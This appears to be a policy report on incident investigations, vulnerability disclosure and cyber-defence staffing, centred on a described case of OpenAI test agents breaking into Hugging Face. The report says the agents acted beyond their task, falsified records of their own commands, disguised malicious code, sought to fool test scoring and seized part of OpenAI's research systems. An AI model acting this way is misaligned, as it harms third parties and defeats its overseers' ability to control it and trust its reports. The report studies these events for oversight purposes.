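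The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by exempting small companies from its audits. California's proposal is less clear, because the governor's announcement refers to standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties for major developers. The legislature could clarify this by copying the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds, though it should also allow officials to lower them. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so it could miss a small company that finds a cheap way to build a very capable model.

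The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed audit system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It notes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophes and could miss harms to civil rights.

Supporters of a narrow scope can reply that no single auditor has the skills to examine everything. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) itself stresses how hard it is to build tests that measure what assessors want to know, and a wider scope would require more of them. The FRONTIER Act would also still let states address everyday harms by regulating how people use AI and enforcing their general laws.

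But an audit can fail if its scope is too narrow. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently covered too little to change what employers did. A verifier looking only for catastrophic risk could likewise approve a developer whose agents regularly break into other people's systems. None of the break-ins at the South Korean banks, Hugging Face or Australia's Medicare portal is known to have come close to 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers could require auditors to check for such break-ins, however small the damage.

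## Independent investigation after an incident

Incident reports and audits rarely establish why a break-in happened, so somebody has to investigate afterwards.

The right fix depends on why the incident happened. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face to steal an answer key. If that were the full explanation, better protection for answer keys might prevent a repeat. Three weeks later, outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scoring, often because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Other developers can check their own tests for tasks like these.

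An investigation can also show which warning signs people missed. OpenAI calculated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on the test.

### The terms of the OpenAI inquiry

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company made the incident public. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice in August, for a total of six days on site. They received no compensation apart from the free AI analysis.

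The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they cooperated and whether they hid their actions. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether there was a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

OpenAI also set the period the inquiry covered, which formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the material came from the last week. OpenAI said it chose these dates because agents first gained administrator control of the package service on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. The inquiry therefore left out the first messages and internet access in May, as well as the days after 13 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

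The investigators spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. OpenAI limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

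### What the extra days revealed

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second, the investigators checked whether any transcripts were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. A complete set would have included all of those agents. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

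OpenAI then provided a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the rest to a particular agent.

They learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified some records of their own commands. Cotra said it took them until the last day to understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves, according to a *New York Times* report in *The Indian Express*. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account would have left out both findings, even if nobody at the company had hidden anything.

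The investigators found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task but rarely stopped for that reason. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the others. A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents had considered alerting a human, and none had tried to.

The evidence on motive is less firm. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found 97 were interested in the scoring, but 89 also wanted solutions or other agents' records. It judged scoring to be the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI, in its account published the same day, still named the search for solutions as a primary driver.

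### Falsified records and credulous analysis

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the transcripts had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI analysis did not make the deception clear. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

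Wijk called the analysis "very credulous", and Greenblatt jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". They noticed no outright lies by the AI analysts but weren't confident they would have caught one. Rerunning part of the analysis with another developer's model would be a sensible check, though OpenAI would have to give that model access to its confidential transcripts.

The falsified records create a similar uncertainty. The falsifications the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would be harder to find. OpenAI also copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out.

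### The dispute over who set the terms

Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained to OpenAI that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. He also listed questions OpenAI had not answered, such as how often its models had reached the internet without permission. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the inquiry had arguably missed the most important part, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems.

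A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was posted, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish the records of what their agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

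OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. It called the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry" and said it would use the experience to better support future investigations. The company deserves some credit. Platformer points out that it did not have to make this much detail public, and the investigators found its staff forthcoming.

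But the investigators also acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the published report is unflattering to OpenAI. The investigation's scope is a bigger problem than the report's tone, because the agreement gave the investigators no mandate to ask why staff had let the test continue in June.

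### METR's proposal for routine investigations

METR had published its own plan for such inquiries the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that developers would keep systematic records of cases in which agents defied their developers' or users' intentions, then investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

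The first part of an investigation would establish what the agents did, how their reasoning changed, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. The second would look for the root cause, including whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

This kind of investigation requires much more access than OpenAI gave. Investigators would run the models themselves to try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, somebody would also train a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner.

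The OpenAI inquiry covered much of the first part but almost none of the second. OpenAI investigated the training on its own and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the unreleased model. In one case, training had rewarded an agent for exploiting a flaw to copy the answer it was supposed to work out. That may be the most useful finding for other developers, but METR and Redwood had no opportunity to check it.

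### Public review boards

The US once had a public body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, that could have done some of this work. Set up in 2022, it brought together federal officials and people from private companies to investigate major cyber incidents. After Chinese state-backed hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023 and gained access to US government email accounts, the board blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". Egan and Nie report that Microsoft accepted responsibility and said it was working on all 16 of the board's recommendations.

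The board achieved this with part-time members, limited resources and no power to subpoena evidence. The Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025 as part of a drive against "the misuse of resources".

Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board, which drew on the American model, conducts no-fault reviews after major incidents to learn what went wrong. Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, it can require a company involved in an incident to produce documents if a voluntary request fails.

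In February 2026 Egan and Nie proposed an AI Security Review Board for the US. Its full-time members would come from government, industry and civil society, and would include experts on how models and agents behave. The board would have its own budget and subpoena power, and would publish its findings.

| | METR and Redwood inquiry | Cyber Safety Review Board | Australia's board | Proposed AI Security Review Board |
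|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel evidence | None | None | Documents, after a voluntary request fails | Subpoena |
| Independence | Unpaid, but OpenAI set the scope and access | Part-time members from government and companies; dissolved by the administration | Independent oversight board | Independent, with full-time members |
| Publication | Yes, after OpenAI's redactions | Yes, in the Microsoft case | Yes, without sensitive information | Yes |
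| Freedom from blame | Studied the agents' conduct, not the staff's | Named the company's errors | No-fault | Aims to hold companies accountable |
| Preservation of logs | Up to OpenAI | No power to order it | Can demand only what still exists | No separate duty proposed |

The proposal's emphasis on accountability could conflict with the no-fault approach. The employee who let a test continue can best explain why, but may say very little if the answer could end their career. A board could still publish a company's mistakes if it protected the people who described them.

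### What the boards would have changed at OpenAI

If the Cyber Safety Review Board had still existed, it could have asked OpenAI about the whole period from May to July. OpenAI would have found it harder to refuse a government board than a nonprofit, but it could still have refused. The board might also have included people from OpenAI's competitors, and its expertise was in networks rather than in why models misbehave.

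Australia's board would have been better suited to the Medicare breach than to an attack on an American company, though the breach's effects might have been too minor for it to qualify for a review. The board's no-fault approach would have been useful in San Francisco, where the largest gap in the public account is about staff decisions.

The proposed AI board would have made the most difference. It could have subpoenaed the May records, the alerts and internal messages from June, and the training data, regardless of the dates OpenAI preferred. It might also have arranged to run the locked-away model in a secure facility. It would probably have taken longer than METR and Redwood did, so a short first report would still have been valuable.

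Investigators cannot obtain a record that no longer exists, even with a subpoena. When OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July, responders followed good practice by preserving its storage, but rebuilding the service then cleared the live message board. A simple rule would require a developer, from the moment it discovers an incident, to keep the logs, agents' messages and model versions involved. Investigators could decide later which of them were important.

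### The official inquiries

Several authorities opened their own inquiries into the case. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). They also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it could show that it had them under control.

Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the state is examining whether OpenAI broke consumer protection laws. Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, has also served a subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

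Casar and other members of Congress called for hearings and a full investigation in August. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, began an inquiry in September and asked for internal communications by 1 October. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports his complaint that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. OpenAI answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

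The state subpoenas could reach the evidence from May and June that METR and Redwood did not see. But the states are trying to establish whether OpenAI broke the law, not why the agents behaved as they did, and much of what they collect may never become public. The threat of legal action also gives OpenAI a reason to say less. It hired CrowdStrike and other outside experts to assist its lawyers, which can help keep their work out of court.

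Plane crashes raise the same problem. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so the board can look for the cause while the courts decide who pays. A board investigating AI incidents would need similar protection to work alongside prosecutors.

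## Turning a warning into coordinated action

An investigation can take months, but people usually have to act on a warning within days. The right response depends on what the warning is about. If someone has found a flaw in widely used software, the software's developers need to have a patch ready before attackers learn of the flaw. If attackers are already inside a network, the victim has to shut them out immediately. If attackers are using an AI model, its developer or a government can restrict access to it.

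### From finder to patch

The usual way to handle a new flaw is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder privately tells the software's maker, who confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a patch. Both keep the flaw secret until an agreed publication date. After publication, attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, so users need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

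AI has made that race much harder for defenders. Hackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The article also cites the security firm Mandiant, which said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days.

Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI has proposed, based on the two-month effort it helped coordinate to fix PHP. The maintainers and a few researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix. They then use frontier models to look for ways around the fix. Next, selected organisations get a head start on preparing defences. A security company, for example, might write a filter that blocks the attack before it reaches the vulnerable software.

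Governments are notified third. In the PHP case, these included the White House, CISA and international partners. Once the plans are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators. After publication, everyone involved issues guidance and keeps helping while users install the patch.

The order in which organisations are warned depends on how many others each can protect, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation gets only the details it needs, and the maintainers make the final decision.

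The disclosure timetable has to change if details of the flaw leak or attackers start exploiting it. Amazon spotted someone trying to exploit the PHP flaws four days before publication, according to the Hindustan Times opinion piece *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. If maintainers who hear of such an attempt publish immediately, they help everyone who can patch quickly but also show other attackers where to look. In the PHP case, the leak left maintainers with little choice.

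### A growing backlog

Coordinated disclosure depends on software makers being able to keep up with the reports they receive. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (May 2026) described a flood of worthless AI-generated reports, which hit open-source projects hardest. Some experienced researchers were losing interest in reporting flaws because the people handling reports could no longer tell them apart from spammers.

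Reports from skilled users have since become more reliable. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the worry about false findings was "probably a bit outdated". In November, the EU's cyber security agencies reported on a review that used frontier models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. Maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. However, experts worked alongside the models in that review, and volunteer maintainers also receive reports from people who have only a chatbot.

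As reports improve, the main delay shifts from checking flaws to fixing them. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which found one of the PHP flaws, finds and helps repair flaws in open-source software. On 25 October its public dashboard listed 1,995 findings in 68 projects, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). The programme had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 466, equal to 23% of all findings. The findings vary in severity, and users still have to install the accepted patches.

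A backlog like this grows quickly. If finders report 1,000 serious flaws a week and defenders fix 400, the backlog grows by 600 a week and reaches 6,000 after ten weeks. The danger depends on which 4,000 flaws the defenders fixed during that time. The percentages below are illustrative.

| Type of flaw | Found in ten weeks | Chance of exploitation if unfixed | Left if defenders fix the oldest first | Left if they fix the riskiest first |
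|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the internet, easy to exploit | 1,000 | 10% | 600 | 0 |
| On the internet, hard to exploit | 2,000 | 1% | 1,200 | 0 |
| On internal systems only | 7,000 | 0.2% | 4,200 | 6,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Expected number exploited | | | About 80 | 12 |

Both approaches leave 6,000 flaws unfixed, but fixing the riskiest first cuts by 85% the number that attackers are expected to exploit. In October, Jay Gazlay, a senior vulnerability official at CISA, similarly urged federal agencies to concentrate on systems that face the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He said most other flaws "can be safely ignored".

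Ranking flaws works only if an organisation knows what it owns. If it wrongly listed one in five of the easy internet-facing flaws as internal, most of those would stay in the backlog, and the expected number exploited would rise from 12 to about 28. Gazlay therefore wants agencies to keep full inventories of their systems and to make suppliers list the components in their software.

Faster discovery would also reduce the benefit. If finders reported 2,000 flaws a week in the same proportions and defenders still fixed 400, even perfect ranking would leave unfixed about 48 that attackers could be expected to exploit.

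A flaw's low ranking may not stay correct for long. Gazlay's team used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only disrupt a service, into one that let them run their own code. The PHP weakness had also seemed harmless for two years. Defenders can leave low-ranked flaws unfixed for now, but should recheck them whenever more capable models appear.

### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

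The US government has set up a clearinghouse to help with this ranking. Executive Order 14409, which also covers pre-release testing, gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. According to the Federal Register text, the clearinghouse has three jobs: to coordinate scanning so that participants don't duplicate work, to find and confirm flaws, and to decide which repairs come first and help distribute the patches.

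The administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The administration did not name the private members at launch or say which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day.

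Anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they prefer, through VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon University, as Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains. In August, CISA and the Treasury added software that checks the reports and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports become cases in VINCE and go through the existing disclosure process, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. By late October, Gazlay said, Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases.

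That would require many people as well as software. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon team that coordinates disclosure didn't have the funding for enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. In her company's *Gold Eagle* post, she pointed out that most organisations still lack basic processes for dealing with flaws, so some may be unable to act on a good alert.

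Moussouris also called a single store of unpatched flaws a "bug jackpot" for hackers. Banks are also worried because the Treasury had promised to keep the results of their security scans private, including from regulators. American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* notes that this promise is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse meant to share findings across government.

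Some critics would rather not have a new clearinghouse. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor wants the government to restaff CISA, which Congress had already assigned much of this work. Several critics work for companies that sell related services, and Lorenc's company runs its own coordination project. But the critics are right that researchers have worked with CISA and Carnegie Mellon for years and have little reason to think of the Treasury when they find a flaw.

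Gold Eagle is probably most useful after someone has confirmed a flaw. Software makers know their own code, but the government may know which industries a foreign military is targeting. It could use that knowledge to tell a water company which patch to install first, or how to protect a pump controller that the company can't patch. Moussouris suggested that officials record a baseline so that people can later judge whether Gold Eagle made a difference. The time from a confirmed report to an installed patch would be a better measure than the number of reports received.

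### Giving defenders the model first

A clearinghouse shares information about flaws that someone has already found. Developers can also help defenders find new flaws by giving them access to a powerful model before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, which gave security companies and operators direct access to advanced models such as Mythos.

The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls Glasswing a success and prefers it to a government clearinghouse, which it considers slow. Early access to the model does let an operator search its own systems and start repairs without waiting for an official. But the developer chooses who gets the model. The operator of a small water plant might never hear of the programme, and might have no staff who could use the model.

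The executive order partly addresses this by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for essential services and organisations with few resources, according to Exame. The subsidy is a discount on OpenAI's own products and doesn't pay for the engineers who would have to install the patches.

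In April, OpenAI proposed expanding defenders' access to such models, while Anthropic favoured tighter control, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Wider access reaches more defenders but gives attackers more chances to pose as defenders. OpenAI has since divided its programme, Daybreak, into a general tier for defence and a more restricted tier for authorised research with stronger models.

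Some European agencies have already used this access. OpenAI reports that Poland's national response team used its models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. Stopping observed attacks is better evidence of a benefit than a count of flaws found, though OpenAI chose which examples to report.

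Defenders can also lose access to AI models during an attack. In October, attackers targeted the coding-tool company OpenCode continuously for 48 hours. OpenCode used frontier models to defend itself until their safety filters began blocking its requests, much as had happened to Hugging Face in July. It had already applied to OpenAI's programme for defenders and, by luck, was accepted during the attack.

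In Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, two Yale law students propose an emergency service for such victims. A victim who called the government would get perhaps 72 hours of monitored access to a model without the usual filters. CISA could vouch for many callers because nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations already use its free scanning service. The students add that lying to a federal agency is a crime, but that would hardly deter a hacker abroad. Checking callers against a list made in advance looks much safer, though it would leave out any small business that had never registered.

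### OpenAI's plan for defenders

On 21 October, the day the PHP patches came out, OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a plan for strengthening cyber defence. It calls the present a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong hacking capabilities become widely available.

The plan asks governments to require developers, the companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for investment in cyber security and stronger public institutions. OpenAI wants defenders to have advanced AI and also to deal with older problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

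OpenAI has an interest in this plan because it sells the models it wants defenders to use, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier. Sharing responsibility for security among so many parties could make it harder to assign blame when a developer's agents escape. Even so, the advice about old problems is sound. Gazlay also said that attackers mostly still get in with familiar tools, and a new model won't help a company that doesn't install patches.

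In its disclosure process, OpenAI raises the harder question of whether a government or operator that has lost administrative access to a system should be able to use a flaw to get back in and patch it. OpenAI limits the question to systems that they own or have authority to manage. It also imagines permanently scanning the whole internet and either alerting a site's owner or patching the site directly. Alerts seem fairly uncontroversial, but an automatic patch could break a site whose owner doesn't know that anyone has changed it.

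### Restricting the attacker's model or tool

Besides patching the flaw, defenders can try to take away the AI that attackers use to exploit it. The quickest way is for the AI's developer to close the attacker's account, as Anthropic did during the Claude Code campaign. Closing the account doesn't affect other customers, but the attacker can open another one or switch to an open-weight model, so the developer should also tell victims and other developers what it has seen.

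Removing public code, as ARTEX's developer did, achieves less. It may stop casual users from finding a tool and end its official updates, but it can't disable copies people already have.

Governments can restrict an entire model, as the US did with its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order barred foreign nationals from both models until the end of the month.

A restriction by nationality blocks allied defenders as well as hostile spies. A European security team using Mythos 5 to search for flaws would have had to stop or find another model. If a similar order had covered OpenAI's models, the Polish team could have lost the tool it was using on MikroTik routers. NATO, which has used up to 300 billion tokens (small chunks of text) a month on its defensive work, could also have lost access. American criminals would have kept their access, and foreign attackers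 could still have used open-weight models.

An order that exempted named allied agencies would do less damage. Officials could draw up the list in advance, since they will have little time to check anyone's credentials in an emergency.

The most drastic measure is to shut a model down. California's November proposal and the FRONTIER Act would each give officials some form of this power. OpenAI told Governor Newsom in October that it would support a requirement for "effective shutdown controls", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a November paper, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called technical kill switches redundant.

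The Hugging Face case partly supports both positions. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the hacking test in June without a new switch, but they decided not to. However, the agents later took control of part of OpenAI's research systems. A shutdown control that depended on those systems might have failed, so developers should keep such controls separate and test them.

A shutdown works only on models a company runs, so it would not affect copies of open-weight models. It would also cut off every defender who relies on the model, possibly in the middle of an attack. Stopping one test or one group of accounts would usually be better, and a wider shutdown could exempt hospitals and response teams.

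### Protecting systems before a patch arrives

Victims can't wait for a clearinghouse or a court once an intruder is inside their systems. The security firm Elastic found that attackers used stolen passwords and keys an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. An employee who has to find a senior manager before disconnecting a server will probably act too late.

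CISA's alert of 30 November advises organisations to decide in advance who can contain an attack, and to practise containing one. It also recommends taking unnecessary systems off the internet, dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely, and storing logs where attackers can't alter them. These steps help whether or not an attack uses AI, and they protect against flaws nobody has found yet.

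If a flaw is severe enough and no safe patch is available, the remaining option is to take the affected systems offline. At least nine countries, including Canada and the UK, took government websites offline as a precaution because of the PHP flaws. This protected the sites but, much as an attack might have, left citizens without their services.

### The outages of November 2026

Patching can also cause failures. On Thursday 12 November, a Microsoft outage disrupted email and other services. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the US for four and a half hours, the longest halt since September 2001. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had failures on Monday, as did Apple and the NSA on Tuesday, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026).

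The NSA said that its network had suffered a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that the cause was patches for the PHP flaw found with AI. If he was right, the NSA damaged its own network by patching, after telling everyone else in October to patch or disconnect. But he told Congress that the cause was "routine upgrades" and that there was no sign the outages were related, according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*. The two accounts are compatible if the NSA installed the PHP patch during scheduled work, although "routine" would be an unusual description of that patch.

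Townhall's *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages* (2026) quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying she expected that defenders' hurried patching was causing the outages. Senator Mark Warner said AI was creating enormous pressure to patch many flaws at once. Neither had shown that hurried patching caused any particular outage.

| Claim | Evidence by late November | Established? |
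|---|---|---|
| A faulty update caused Apple's outage | Apple said so and ruled out a cyberattack | Yes, on Apple's word |
| PHP patches caused the NSA's outage | Clayton said so; the NSA spoke only of maintenance | Likely, but not confirmed in detail |
| Rushed fixes for AI-found flaws caused the other outages | General statements by officials; anonymous accounts of private talks with Congress | No |
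| All the outages had one cause | Clayton saw no sign of it | No |
| Attackers or AI agents caused the outages | Officials and companies said they had no evidence of this | No |

Outside experts were less willing to rule out a common cause. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Herbert Lin of Stanford University said that a common agent seemed very unlikely but remained possible. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, argued in the same article that coincidence was statistically improbable, and he pointed to something shared, such as a supplier or an update. Testing that claim would require knowing how many large outages occur in an ordinary week. Separate failures could also cluster if many organisations were hurrying to patch old systems at the same time.

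There is better evidence that patches for AI-found flaws can break things. The security firm Trail of Bits, which runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, reviewed more than 130 code changes that projects had accepted and found 21 new faults. Sixteen affected how the software worked, one slowed it down and four caused trouble in building or testing it. None broke a security protection. The firm was reviewing its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate the number of faults.

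Former officials warned that hurried patching raises the risk of downtime when people aren't careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). The usual precaution is to install a patch in stages. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 servers and a bad patch would crash all of them. If it patches 50 first and waits a day, it will probably lose only those 50. However, the other 950 remain open to attack for another day.

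Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the same factors as the ranking. For an internal server that attackers can't easily reach, an extra day of testing adds little risk. For a public website with a flaw that attackers are already using, a day may be too long, and it might be better to block the attack with a filter or take the site offline while the organisation tests the patch.

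## The staff, powers and money the arrangements need

The arrangements need staff to read incident reports, rank flaws and phone hospitals. In the US, much of that work falls to CISA, which had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November 2026 than in January 2025, according to hearing figures reported in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The bodies that specialise in AI models are far smaller, and most can't force developers to answer questions.

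### What the work requires

The Hugging Face break-in spread over a weekend, so a body that takes in urgent reports needs people on duty at all hours. An analyst has perhaps 1,500 working hours a year after leave, training and meetings. A year has 8,760 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes about six analysts, and two desks take about 12. The 15-person clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024 could staff two desks, with about three people left for other work.

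Some of those analysts need to understand both intrusions and AI models. A specialist in intrusions may see only familiar techniques in a victim's logs, while an AI researcher may not know which of an agent's actions would endanger a real network. Few people know both fields well, so an agency may have to assign a specialist from each to a case.

Tests of unreleased models need secure computers that the model cannot escape and spies cannot break into. The agency also needs a model that will analyse attack data without refusing. Hugging Face found one only by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

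Staff who handle secret intelligence need security clearances, and clearing them can take longer than recruiting them. In September, CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

An agency's remaining two requirements are harder to buy. It needs legal power to obtain a developer's records, and people at power and water companies who know whom to call. An industry source told Axios that cuts at CISA had left companies less sure whom to share threat information with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

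### CISA after the cuts

CISA's staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. The agency's vacancy rate was about 40% across key mission areas, according to a memo that Cybersecurity Dive obtained in November 2025.

A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security in early 2026 made this worse. Only about 40% of CISA's staff could keep working, and acting director Nick Andersen told Congress that six technical experts had resigned in a single day. MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says* reports that some of the six worked on the team that hunts for intruders.

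When a programme depends on one person, losing that person does more damage than the headcount shows. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that David Stern, the driving force behind CISA's ransomware warnings, is among those who have left.

The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut about $700 million and 900 jobs from CISA. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* reports that the White House accused the agency of censorship and said the cuts would remove redundant advisers and programmes. Yet in June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he wanted to recruit roughly 600 people.

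By 25 November, according to the White House, CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles, expected over 400 more in the coming months and had waived its hiring limits. Even if all 400 arrive and nobody leaves, the agency will probably still be several hundred short of its January 2025 size. New staff will also take time to learn which operators need help and to earn their trust.

### The bodies that test models

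CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan. It says the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

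FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

Money wouldn't give CAISI steady leadership or make officials listen to it. The White House removed one director after four days in April, his successor resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now acting as director. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House. An official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move might give CAISI more influence, but critics told the Associated Press that political pressure could alter or mute its findings.

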